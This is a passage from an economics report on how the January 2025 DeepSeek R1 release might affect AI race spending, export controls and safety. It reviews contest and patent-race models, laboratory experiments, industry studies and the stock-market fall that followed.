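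Nearly all of the increase in spending comes before the rivals are close. When the advantage *a* falls from 4 to 2, each side spends 39% more. From 2 to 1.25 the increase is 11%, and from 1.25 to 1 it is barely 1%. News of a close rival should therefore have a large effect on people who had thought the rival was far behind and almost none on people who already thought it was close. In January 2025, some Americans thought China was years behind and others thought it was only months behind. The model doesn't convert months into a value of *a*, however, so the percentages show how the response changes as the gap narrows but not how large it is likely to be.

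Spending in the formula depends on the advantage the players believe the leader has, and they may learn of a change at different times. DeepSeek, for example, knew how good R1 was before anyone in America did. If the leader discovers that its advantage is 2 rather than 4 while the follower still spends 16, the leader's best reply is to spend 20.3. This rises to 22.2 only after the follower has adjusted too.

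Spending is also proportional to V. If both sides decide that the prize is worth 10% more, both spend 10% more, whatever the gap between them. That is about eight times the effect of closing the gap from 1.25 to 1. For companies that were already nearly level, a change of mind about the value of AI could easily affect spending more than a change of mind about the competition. The two sides may also value the prize differently. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives the general solution for that case. Two equally able players who value the prize at 100 and 50 spend 22.2 and 11.1. If the second comes to value it at 100, both spend 25. By this reasoning, if the Chinese government cared more about AI after R1, its American rivals would spend more too.

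### More than two companies

Treating the United States as one player leaves out the important competition among American AI companies. The general solution also covers contests with more players, where the prediction for the leaders can reverse.

Suppose three equally good American companies and one Chinese company compete for a prize of 100. If the American companies have an advantage of 1.5 or more, the Chinese company spends nothing and each American company spends 22.2. If the advantage falls to 1.25, the Chinese company enters and spends 10.4, while each American company reduces its spending to 20.8. At parity, each of the four spends 18.8. Between the first case and parity, total spending rises from 66.7 to 75, but the American companies' combined spending falls from 66.7 to 56.3. Each American company already had two equal rivals giving it a reason to spend, and a third mostly lowers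 its chance of winning.

The common claim that a close rival makes the leader try harder is therefore most likely to hold for a leader that had thought itself well ahead, or for a government that sees its whole country as one contestant. It is less likely to hold for a company like OpenAI, which was already racing Google and Anthropic.

### Cheaper effort

R1 was news about the cost of AI as well as the gap between rivals. Suppose each unit of effort costs *c* instead of 1. Each player now stops when one more unit adds *c* to its expected winnings, so effort becomes aV / (c(1 + a)²). Spending is effort multiplied by *c*, so the cost cancels out and spending stays at aV / (1 + a)². At parity with a prize of 100, halving the cost doubles each side's effort from 25 to 50, but each still spends 25. Both sides have twice as much computing and the same chance of winning.

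The cancellation can also occur when each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. The formulas in *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) correspond to a cost that grows with the square of effort. In that case, halving the cost of any given level of effort raises effort by only 41%, but spending is still unchanged.

This result requires costs to fall for both sides. If only the follower's costs halve, each of its dollars buys twice as many tickets, which is the same as halving *a*, so the rivals are closer. Because DeepSeek published its methods, R1's low cost was at least partly news of lower costs for both sides.

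The other assumption, that the prize V is fixed, is perhaps more doubtful. If cheaper AI brings in more customers, V rises and so does spending. In the model's terms, investors and executives who argued over whether cheap models meant fewer chip sales were mostly disagreeing about the size of V.

### Copying

Spending also depends on what the loser gets. Suppose the follower can copy the winning model and take 40 of the leader's 100, so that winning is worth only 60 to the leader. The follower gets 100 if it wins and 40 if it loses, so it too gains only 60 by winning. At parity each spends 15 instead of 25. If the leader can also copy a winning follower, each side gets 60 by winning and 40 by losing. Winning then adds only 20, and each side spends 5.

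Open-weight releases and distillation make copying easier, which weakens the leader's reason to pay for the next advance and gives it a reason to make copying harder. Piazza and Zheng (2019), in *Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail*, study the opposite case, in which catching up costs a follower more the further behind it is. Leaders then innovate to widen the gap, because a larger lead protects them. A lead gives much less protection if a follower can distil a model for a small fraction of what it cost to build.

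### Races that unfold over time

Competitors in a lottery contest choose their effort once, whereas AI companies choose again after every release. Being ahead at one release may also help a company stay ahead at the next. The earliest patent race models did not capture this effect. In them, a firm's past research did not change its current chance of a discovery, so no firm could be ahead.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that a tiny lead can end a race. In its first model, a firm's chance of making the discovery grows with its past research, and research is profitable for one firm but not for two. If both continue, the firm that started earlier will be the first to reach the point where staying in is worthwhile even against a rival, and the other will then have to quit at a loss. The later firm can foresee this, so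 it quits at once. It does so even if its chance of making the discovery first is almost as good as the leader's, because it can never become the more likely winner.

Competition resumes if the follower can leapfrog the leader, either through a lucky breakthrough in an early stage of the research or through secrecy. In a second model, each firm advances zero, one or two steps per period and sees its rival's move only after the period ends. Two steps cost more than twice as much as one, so a firm with no competition moves slowly. The table shows the outcome when the leader has one step left, for a prize of 100 and costs of 5 for one step and 12 for two (numbers chosen here for illustration).

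| Leader's lead | Leader's average steps | Follower's average steps |
|---|---|---|
| two steps or more | 1 | 0 |
| one step | 1.76 | 0.28 |
| none | 2 | 2 |

When the leader is one step ahead, both firms randomize, with the leader sprinting 76% of the time and the follower giving up 86% of the time. If the leader always went slowly, the follower would sprint and tie, but if the leader always sprinted, the follower would quit and the leader could then save money by slowing down.

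As in the lottery contest, both sides work hardest when level, but here their behaviour changes only over the follower's last two steps, so moving from ten steps behind to three has no effect. As the information lag gets shorter, the firms come to compete only when exactly tied. AI companies do face such a lag, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes one in its model of AI development, where rivals can observe a company's internal capabilities only after a delay. A follower that might draw level before the leader notices has more reason to keep going.

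A fixed finish line also means that cheaper research can reduce spending. Two tied firms with eight steps to go sprint for four periods and spend 48 each. If all costs halve, they cover the same distance for 24 each. But the lower costs would also make it worthwhile to sprint for a prize sixteen steps away, which would bring spending back to 48 each. Whether cheaper training lowers spending therefore depends on whether companies aim for a particular level of capability or keep raising their target.

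Two models from 1987 add luck at every stage and get smoother results. In Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty*, the leader makes greater efforts than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap shrinks. *Dynamic R&D Competition*, by Grossman and Shapiro, models a two-stage race in which the leader also does more research, and both firms do more if the follower catches up. The leader has more at stake because one more success may settle the race in its favour, while the follower needs a success just to draw level.

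*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) models what happens when competition in the product market gets tougher. In the model, this encourages innovation among level firms, which can escape the pressure by pulling ahead, and discourages it among laggards, because catching up would only lead to a fight over thin profits. This suggests that a price war like the one R1 threatened would encourage innovation at a company nearly level with its rivals and discourage it at one far behind.

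### Models in which closeness does not bring the fiercest race

Several race models contradict these predictions. In the earlier *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. The rival affects the winner's behavior only in the first stage, if at all.

In the 1987 models, the follower does less research than the leader and tends to fall further behind. Doraszelski objected in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (2003) that real laggards often try harder to catch up. When the company Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998, the project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003, and Celera, despite starting late, completed a draft in 2000.

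Doraszelski's model gives each firm a stock of knowledge, *z*, which grows with its research effort, *u*, and may fade over time. A firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment is

h = λu + γz^ψ,

where λ and γ set how much present and past research matter, and ψ sets how quickly the return to knowledge rises or tails off. A firm with a large stock may succeed without trying very hard. Its position in the race is already worth a lot, so winning outright adds less, and it tends to ease off. As the race goes on, the follower ends up working harder than the leader. Total spending is not necessarily highest when the two are level. A firm's answer to a rival's progress also depends on its own stock: with plenty of knowledge it responds aggressively, and with little it gives way. The follower can also work less than the leader early on, if knowledge brings increasing returns.

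Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, models a race with no finish line. Two firms keep innovating, and their relative position is the difference between the number of innovations each has made. A firm invests when it is far enough ahead to make its lead last, or when it is behind and wants to regain the lead. Competition is generally not fiercest when the firms are closest.

AI development resembles Hörner's model more than a race for a single patent, since o1, R1, o3 and Kimi K3 followed one another and none ended the contest. Doraszelski's model also fits reasonably well, because AI companies build on what they have learned. But many people in the industry think some future level of AI could give its first owner a lasting advantage, and if they are right, the race does have a finish line. Theory alone is not enough to determine which description applies. The models that predict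 more effort near parity are older and simpler, but they are no better supported than the others.

A follower may also change its method instead of its effort. In *Two Ways to the Top*, firms can choose between a reliable way to innovate and a "crazy" one. The reliable way gets more expensive for the follower as it falls further behind. The crazy way has a low chance of success, but its cost does not depend on the gap, so a follower that is far enough behind switches to it. A surprising result from a distant rival is therefore less strange than it looks, and it may be weak evidence that the rival can repeat it.

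### Hindering the rival

A leader can also stay ahead by *raising a rival's costs*, as the United States does with its export controls on chips. A leader will do more of this if it yields more advantage per dollar than research does.

In the lottery contest, making the follower's effort 10% more expensive has the same effect as raising the leader's advantage, *a*, by 10%. With a prize of 100, this adds 2.4 to the leader's expected profit when *a* is 4, 2.8 when it is 2, 2.7 when it is 1.25 and 2.4 at parity. The benefit hardly depends on the gap, so in this model a leader has no particular reason to start hindering a rival just because the rival has come close.

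The result is very different in the race with an information lag. With the same prize and costs as before, a firm one step from the end raises its expected profit from 38 to 88 by pushing a tied rival back one step. Pushing back a rival that is already one step behind adds only 7, and pushing back a rival two steps behind adds nothing because that rival has already dropped out. So the case for hindering a rival more when the gap closes rests on the assumption that a small lead can decide the race. American officials who thought AI worked that way had good reason to tighten controls after R1, more than those who expected a long series of close contests.

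Hindering a rival widens the gap and brings back the discouragement effect, so in the lottery contest both sides spend less on research. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026) show in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* that an organiser who wants as much effort as possible, and may treat the players differently, gives the weaker one a head start (possibly of zero). Export controls are closer to a head start for the stronger one. That makes sense if the aim is to win rather than to get the most research done, but it means that more hindering does not automatically go with more effort from the leader.

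The models also leave out the follower's longer-term response. A country that cannot buy chips may learn to make them. The controls would then permanently reduce its dependence on imported chips, after a period of higher costs.

### What each side can see

DeepSeek made R1's weights and much of its method public, which raises the question of whether it matters that rivals can see each other's efforts. *Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) studies lottery contests in which identical players move one after another and can see some or all of the earlier efforts.

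With two players, spending is the same whether or not the second sees the first's choice. If the prize is 1 and the first player spends x₁, the second replies with √x₁ − x₁. The first player's expected profit is then also √x₁ − x₁, which is highest at x₁ = 1/4, and the second player also spends 1/4. Both would spend the same amounts if they chose in secret. With three players, total spending rises from 67% of the prize when all choose in secret to 79% when each sees the earlier choices. Five players who move in turn and see all earlier choices spend more in total than 24 who choose in secret. Early movers spend more to discourage later ones, who cut back by less than that increase.

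Hinnosaar notes that the order of moves does matter between two unequal players. If the leader has an advantage *a* and moves first, the same reasoning as above shows that it spends aV/4 when *a* is below 2. When *a* is 2 or more, the leader spends V/a, which is just enough to make the follower give up.

| Leader's advantage *a* | Each side, if both choose at once | Leader, if it moves first | Follower, if the leader moves first |
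|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 25 | 0 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 50 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 24.7 | 31.3 | 23.4 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

A leader that moves first, such as by publicly committing to a huge data centre, spends most when it is moderately ahead, because it can still deter the follower. As the gap closes further, deterrence stops working and the leader spends less. This seriously weakens the simple prediction about leaders. A company that learns its advantage is 2 instead of 4 should double its spending, but one that learns it is 1 instead of 2 should halve it.

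*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that believes its rival has advanced. The laboratory speeds up if it still has a real chance of catching up and slows down if the rival's lead is out of reach. Ding also cites 2026 work by Kocourek and Kováč and by Shao and colleagues on firms that announce breakthroughs to discourage competitors. R1 is an odd case for these models because the news came from the follower. American companies learned from it that their lead was open to challenge, the condition under which Ding's laboratories speed up.

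### Safety in a close race

Effort can also mean taking less care, as when a company skips tests or releases a model early to gain time. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small theoretical model of this for teams racing to create the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. Enmity, *e*, is 0 if a team does not mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

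Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team is ahead by Δ and picks safety level *s*. The second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so the most it can expect from winning is s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. These are equal when

s = Δ / e,

which is the most safety the leader can afford before the second team finds it worthwhile to undercut it. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.5 means a 50% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.1 means 90%. Halving the enmity brings the 90% down to 80%.

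Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about the teams' capabilities tends to raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with full enmity and capabilities from 0 to 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own; 33% if each knows only its own; and 42% if both know both. When enmity is lower, disaster can be more likely if each team knows only its own capability than if both know both.

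These percentages average over every gap that might come to light. In the model, the leader takes more risk on learning that a rival is close and less on learning that it is far behind. R1 was news of a small gap, so the model predicts more risk-taking, whatever the average effect.

In this model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption with a *decisiveness* parameter, *m*. A country with net performance k₁ beats one with k₂ with probability e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)), so a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time at *m* = 1 and 88% at *m* = 20. When a small lead barely changes the odds of winning, countries gain little by cutting corners, so they stay careful even when they are close. Public knowledge of capabilities is then safer on average than private knowledge, because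 rivals often find out that they are far apart and relax. Public knowledge becomes the more dangerous only when decisiveness is above about 6 in the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, a level at which a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time.

They illustrate the model with Cold War races. President Eisenhower gave the speed of the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. He then made speed the top priority, and the United States reached orbit within four months. The missile race shows the harm that a wrong belief can do. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, so the United States built fast to catch up. In 1961 it learned that it was ahead, with 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Cases picked to illustrate a model are weak evidence for it, and these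 two provide little evidence about safety.

In some models, a close race is no more dangerous than one with a wide gap, or is even less dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a larger gap raises risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, a laggard holds off using a risky technology unless it catches up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which a high enough risk of shared disaster can stop the racing. Hidden capabilities make this restraint harder to sustain, so secrecy is the problem in that model, whereas Armstrong and colleagues would blame openness.

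A close race may also affect what laboratories tell others about danger. In Ding's model, a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability can publish a warning, which helps others defend themselves but can show rivals that it has made progress. Laboratories with valuable leads that a rival could still overturn have the most to lose, so they keep quiet more often. If a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident, it warns only when the extra protection outweighs the extra racing the warning causes, so the warnings it does give reduce the overall risk.

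### Six predictions

The models are too simple to predict the size of an effect, but they do predict its direction, which can be compared with what happened after R1. None of the six predictions below holds in every model.

1. **The leader's effort rises.** This follows from the two-player lottery contest, from Harris and Vickers (1987) and Grossman and Shapiro, and from Fudenberg and colleagues once the follower is within a step. In Harris and Vickers (1985) the rival usually makes no difference. In Hörner a leader may invest most when it is well ahead, and Doraszelski likewise finds that spending need not peak at parity. The lottery contest itself gives the opposite answer for a leader that moves first from a moderate lead, or for several leaders already competing with one another. A rise in American spending would also be weak evidence on its own, because a more valuable prize has the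 same effect.

2. **The follower's effort rises.** Most of the models agree on this, and it holds in the lottery contest whether or not the leader moves first. The exceptions are again Doraszelski and Hörner, whose followers may work hardest while they are behind and ease off as they catch up. Easy copying lowers the follower's effort too.

3. **The rise is larger where the believed gap had been larger.** People who had thought China was years behind should change their plans more than people who had thought it was months behind. This comes from the lottery contest, and it is the best way to tell a response to closeness from a general rise in enthusiasm for AI, which should affect both groups. In Fudenberg and colleagues the size of the change in belief is unimportant and only the last step or two matters. A leader that moves first may raise its spending and then lower it as the gap closes.

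4. **The leader does more to hinder the follower.** The support comes from races that a small lead can decide, as in Fudenberg and colleagues. In the lottery contest the benefit of hindering is about the same at any distance, so closeness alone would not cause more of it.

5. **Care about safety falls.** Armstrong and colleagues predict this most strongly, and Emery-Xu and colleagues agree if small leads are decisive. It may not happen if they are not, or if the shared danger is great enough to stop the race, and in *Safety Not Guaranteed* a smaller gap between very hostile rivals lowers the risk. The models also disagree about who cuts corners: a close leader does so in Armstrong's model, while players who fell behind made more unsafe choices in a laboratory game that Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) describe in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

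6. **Pure cost news need not change spending.** In the lottery contest, cheaper effort for both sides means more effort for the same money. Spending falls if the companies have a fixed goal that they can now reach for less, as in Fudenberg and colleagues, and rises if cheaper AI makes the prize bigger. So a fall in chip purchases after R1 would point to a fixed goal, and a rise would point to a bigger prize or to a response to closeness.

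## How people and firms have behaved in races

Economists have tested race models by paying people to compete in simplified races in the laboratory and by studying research spending in older industries. The experiments are the cleaner test because the experimenter sets the prize and costs and shows both players exactly how far apart they are.

### Effort in laboratory races

Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment*, tested Harris and Vickers' 1987 model, in which the leader works harder than the follower and efforts rise as the gap shrinks. Players invested over several stages and could change their investment as the race went on. Luck affected how fast they advanced.

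Most of the model's predictions failed. Leaders invested no more than followers, except perhaps followers who were a long way behind. Investment mostly did not vary with the gap as predicted, and a widening gap did not leave the leader with almost no competition. Tied players invested more near the end, as predicted, but Zizzo found that players generally invested more the further they had advanced. The model does not explain this general pattern, which may also account for the tied players' behavior.

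A later experiment found a clear effect of closeness. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had 94 people play 470 two-player races in a Montreal laboratory. Their race closely resembles the model by Fudenberg and colleagues in which each firm sees its rival's move only after the period ends. In each round, each player chose to invest 0, 1 or 2 points, at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8 units, and chance did not affect their progress. If both invested in the same round, each gained an extra point, which represents what rivals learn from each other's research. The first to reach 16 points won 20 units, worth 5 Canadian dollars.

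The theory makes the same predictions here as for Fudenberg's race, and the table compares them with the average investment per round. The predictions for players ahead and behind assume a gap of at least two points. Long races started 12 to 16 points from the finish and short ones 4 to 8 points.

| Position | Predicted | Long races | Short races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 2 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
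| Behind | 0 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The order is as predicted, but the differences are much smaller. Leaders invested about 12% less than tied players, rather than the predicted 50% less, and followers kept investing when the theory predicts that most would quit. (The averages include players one point apart, for whom the theory predicts a mixture of choices, so the predicted average for followers is somewhat above zero.) Quitting would usually have saved followers money, since players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. Because followers stayed in the race, leaders had good reason not to slow down.

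People also seem to respond more to their position in a race after they have run several. In the first half of a session, tied players invested 0.5 to 0.7 points more than followers. In the second half, the difference was 0.9 to 1.1 points.

Luck may explain why the two experiments disagree. A two-point lead was almost decisive in Kassab and Xie's race, whereas a follower in Zizzo's could still gain ground by luck. The theory predicts that people respond more sharply to closeness when a small lead settles the outcome. But the experiments differed in other ways, and nobody has varied luck alone.

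Kassab and Xie summarise three related experiments. Breitmoser and colleagues (2010) ran races with no finish line, partly based on Hörner's model, and found that players responded less to the conditions of the race than the theory predicts. In an experiment by Aghion and colleagues (2018), tougher competition in the product market raised research spending by players who were level and lowered it among those who were behind, as their 2005 model had predicted. Silipo (2005) let players cooperate. Those who started level were more likely to do so than those who started apart, but they stopped as the finish approached.

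### Safety in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han designed a race in which players could give up safety for speed. They recruited people online, paired them and asked each to act for a company competing for "technological supremacy". In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more, whatever the other player did. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

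Winners, but not losers, risked losing everything if they had chosen Unsafe. The chance of this setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

A race lasts nine rounds on average. Over that length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect 61 units in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against someone who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize, and can expect about 99 units even in the 90% group. Players therefore had strong reasons both to edge ahead and to fear that a rival would.

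Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two hypotheses before collecting their data. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so. The researchers added the group with a 10% maximum risk after seeing how the first players behaved. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the others, so players responded to a large enough difference in risk.

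The results about rivalry come from an exploratory analysis that the researchers had not planned. They analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants with a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an Unsafe choice. The table gives the main coefficients from the two fullest versions of the regression, one of which also accounts for each player's first-round choice. The *p* value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the factor had no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05.

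| Factor | Without first-round choice | With first-round choice |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent had just chosen Unsafe | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) |
| Each step ahead, when both had just chosen Safe | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
| Change in the effect of position if the player had just chosen Unsafe | +0.448 (p = 0.016) | +0.466 (p = 0.011) |

The opponent's last choice is the most reliable predictor of a player's next one. Its coefficient of 0.640 multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.9, so a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would have a 65% chance after seeing the opponent do it. Players may be imitating their opponents, but a persistently reckless player may also provoke an opponent into choosing Unsafe, and the reckless player's later choices would then match the opponent's without being caused by them. When the researchers used the type of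 regression they had preregistered, which allowed each pair its own baseline, the coefficient fell to 0.282 and was no longer quite significant (p = 0.057).

The evidence that players took more risks when they were behind is weaker than the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by 26% in one version and 21% in the other, but only the first result is significant, and barely. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the coefficients in the table add up to about +0.2, so players were more likely to choose Unsafe if they were ahead. A simpler version with one effect of position for all situations also gives a positive coefficient, 0.106, which is not significant at the 5% level.

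The experiment also does not test Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that people take the most risks when they are close. The regression fits a straight line from far behind to far ahead, with a tie in the middle, so it could not detect a peak in risk-taking at the tie. The rules also gave laggards a reason to be reckless, because a player who expected to lose collected the extra 1.4 units and faced no setback, whereas a real AI accident could harm the losers too.

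To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. With a maximum risk of 10%, always choosing Unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and then copy. The simulation shows how one early Unsafe choice could set off a long series of them. The researchers chose the strategies after seeing how people had played, so the simulation is not independent evidence that this happens.

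### Disk drives

In real industries, firms risk their own money over many years, but researchers can't control the conditions. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) studied hard disk drives because the industry was unusually well suited to detecting races. It found that firms trailing the leader innovated more, even after controls for technological opportunity, shortage of finance, and firms entering and leaving the market. The effect was weaker among firms that made drives for their own use and when there were many entrants, probably because rivals mattered less to a firm's decisions in those cases.

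Lerner's result fits a theory by the economist Jennifer Reinganum. *Is AI like disk drives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the theory in simple terms. A leader that invents a better drive mostly keeps its existing customers, while a trailing firm wins new ones. Suppose the best drive brings in 100 units of profit, and the leader now earns 60 and a follower 20. The leader would gain 40 by inventing the next drive, but the follower would gain 80. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, by contrast, the leader has more at stake because neither firm earns anything until the race ends.

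Researchers who later tracked disk drive density across the industry's history also found that one year's leaders were less likely to innovate the next year than the firms right behind them. Laggards survived longer than they would in a winner-take-all race. These findings support the prediction that a close follower tries hard, but give little support to the prediction that a leader speeds up when a rival approaches.

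AI companies resemble disk-drive makers in some ways. When R1 appeared, OpenAI had far more paying customers to protect than DeepSeek did. But AI companies are also spending in the hope of much larger markets, and the larger those future markets are relative to a leader's existing sales, the less those sales should hold it back.

### Drug research

Textbooks often illustrate R&D races with two drug companies competing for a patent. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, tested whether such companies actually race, using confidential records from ten large pharmaceutical firms over more than 17 years. Cockburn describes the data in *Risk and Return* (1999), a volume from Britain's Office of Health Economics. Five of the firms were American and five European, and together they did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research. The records listed spending on individual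 research programmes, such as one blood-pressure treatment, so Cockburn and Henderson could compare firms working on the same problem.

They first tested whether firms raised spending when their rivals did. A scientific discovery can lead every firm to spend more at once without any of them reacting to the others, so the researchers identified the 100 most cited papers in the life sciences each year and treated each as a possible trigger for spending. Spending was only very weakly correlated across firms, and the correlation disappeared after the researchers accounted for technological opportunity. Changes in spending were not correlated. The best predictor of a programme's budget was its budget the year before, because firms rarely start or stop programmes and usually keep funding steady for three to five years.

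In the second test, Cockburn and Henderson found that firms tended to be more productive when their rivals were. A firm whose rivals were 10% above average in important patents per research dollar was itself about 2% more productive than average. If firms were competing for a limited number of discoveries, one firm's success should have left less for the others. Firms apparently learned more from their rivals' discoveries than they lost by them.

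These results do not prove that the firms ignored one another. Cockburn and Henderson warned that strategic models can produce almost any pattern of spending, including none. In Cockburn's example, a runner who starts 20 metres behind an equally fast rival gives up at once, so nobody sees a race. The study covers only drug discovery, and firms may behave differently in the costly trials that follow.

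Gilbert, who had co-written the Fudenberg model, surveyed research on other industries in 2006 and found little evidence that established firms invest in ways that effectively pre-empt competitors. In Germany, for instance, new entrants invested more in research than established firms, though the established firms spent more on licensing other companies' technology.

Gilbert also used dishwashers to show how hard it is to identify the effect of competition. American dishwasher patents stayed at about 80 a year from 1975 to 1985 and rose to about 300 a year by 2004, while more manufacturers entered the market. But the technology was changing quickly at the same time, and the European entrants brought new ideas, so the rise could have had several causes. The effect of competition on AI spending after R1 is also hard to identify, because rivals, costs and expected demand all changed at once.

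### How far the evidence carries over to AI

Laboratory players make quick decisions for a few dollars or pounds, while an AI company has to persuade its board and investors, order chips and build data centres, which can take years. In Kassab and Xie's experiment, people partly followed the model's logic when its assumptions held exactly, but this does not show how much a company would change a budget of billions. Using ordinary people instead of executives may matter less than it seems, since the practice effect suggests that experience brings behaviour closer to the theory. However, few executives have experience of repeated AI races.

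The players in these studies also always knew the size of the gap, while R1 changed people's beliefs about a gap they could measure only roughly. None of the studies compares people who had overestimated a rival's distance with people who had judged it correctly, so they don't test the prediction that people with the most mistaken beliefs respond most.

The drug study is probably the best guide to interpreting company budgets. If AI companies plan as far ahead as drug companies did, most of their spending in the year after R1 reflected decisions made before it. A change from their earlier plans would therefore be better evidence of a response to R1 than a rise in spending over the previous year. But AI companies may watch one another more closely than drug companies did, because they sell close substitutes and can copy much of what a rival publishes. Drug research offers many separate prizes,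 and patents protect the winners.

Even less of this evidence applies to governments. A two-player experiment has as many contestants as a race between the United States and China, but the players had no voters, armies or allies, and could not interfere with each other. In Kassab and Xie's experiment, players could fall behind only by starting behind or investing less than their rivals. A government can also cut off a rival's supplies, and these experiments do not show whether people would do more of this as a rival drew close.

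## How stock markets reacted

Share prices show when and how investors changed their minds after R1. A share's price depends on the profits investors expect the company to make, so a sudden fall means they now expect less profit or think it less certain. R1 brought news that a Chinese company had nearly caught up and that strong models had become cheaper. Each development should help some companies and hurt others, so it matters which shares fell and how far.

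### The fall of 27 January 2025

R1 came out on Monday 20 January, but prices moved mainly between the close on Friday 24 January and the close on Monday 27 January. According to Taboga, Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell 17.0% in that trading day. The SOX, an index of semiconductor companies, fell 9.1%, the Nasdaq 100 fell 3.0% and the S&P 500 fell 1.5%. Fortune (2025) put Nvidia's loss at roughly $600 billion, which Mellon's *Global Macro Views* describes as a record for a single session. Tufts University's *What We've Learned from the DeepSeek AI Shock, a Year Later* puts the loss across American markets at about $1 trillion, so Nvidia accounted for more than half of it.

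Shares in companies that supply electricity to data centres fell even further. Gulf News' *DeepSeek's AI model just upended the white-hot US power market* reported that the power producer Vistra fell a record 28% and Constellation Energy fell 21%. An analyst quoted in the article attributed the selling to "expectations for how many data center deals can get signed".

Much of the rest of the market rose. The New York Sun's *China's Bargain-Basement DeepSeek Deep Sixes Artificial Intelligence Stocks on Wall Street* reported gains of 2.7% in consumer staples, 2.3% in health care and 0.7% in the Dow Jones index of large established companies. Apple rose about 3%, Meta 1.9% and Amazon 0.2%, while Microsoft fell 2.1% and Alphabet, Google's parent, fell 4.2%. Among Chinese companies, Alibaba gained 2.9% and Tencent 1.4%.

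Semafor reported that Nvidia "recovered a bit" the next day. Confino (2025), in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*, reported the view that the market had overreacted. But after falling 17%, Nvidia's shares had to rise 20% to return to their earlier price, and the wider market had only begun to recover when President Trump announced new tariffs on Mexico, Canada and China on 1 February. A year after R1's release, Nvidia and the stock market as a whole were far above their January 2025 levels. This doesn't prove that the sellers were wrong on the day, because there had been a year of other news since then.

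A share price reflects an average over many possible futures, so Nvidia's 17% fall does not mean that investors expected chip sales to shrink. If they came to believe there was a one-in-three chance that Nvidia was worth half what they had thought, and otherwise did not change their estimates, the price would fall by about 17%.

### Separating R1 from other news

Other things were happening that week. CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, noted that investors were also cautious ahead of a Federal Reserve interest-rate announcement, large companies' earnings reports and important economic data. An *event study* tries to remove the part of a share's movement that would have occurred anyway. In the simplest version, a researcher uses earlier months to estimate how a company's return usually varies with the market's return:

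expected return = α + β × market return.

Here β measures how strongly the share responds to the market, and α is its average return when the market doesn't move. The *abnormal return* is the actual return minus the expected return, and the *cumulative abnormal return* is the sum of abnormal returns over several days. For example, if a chip company has a β of 2 and an α of zero, its expected return on a day when the market falls 1.5% is −3%. If it actually falls 17%, its abnormal return is −14%.

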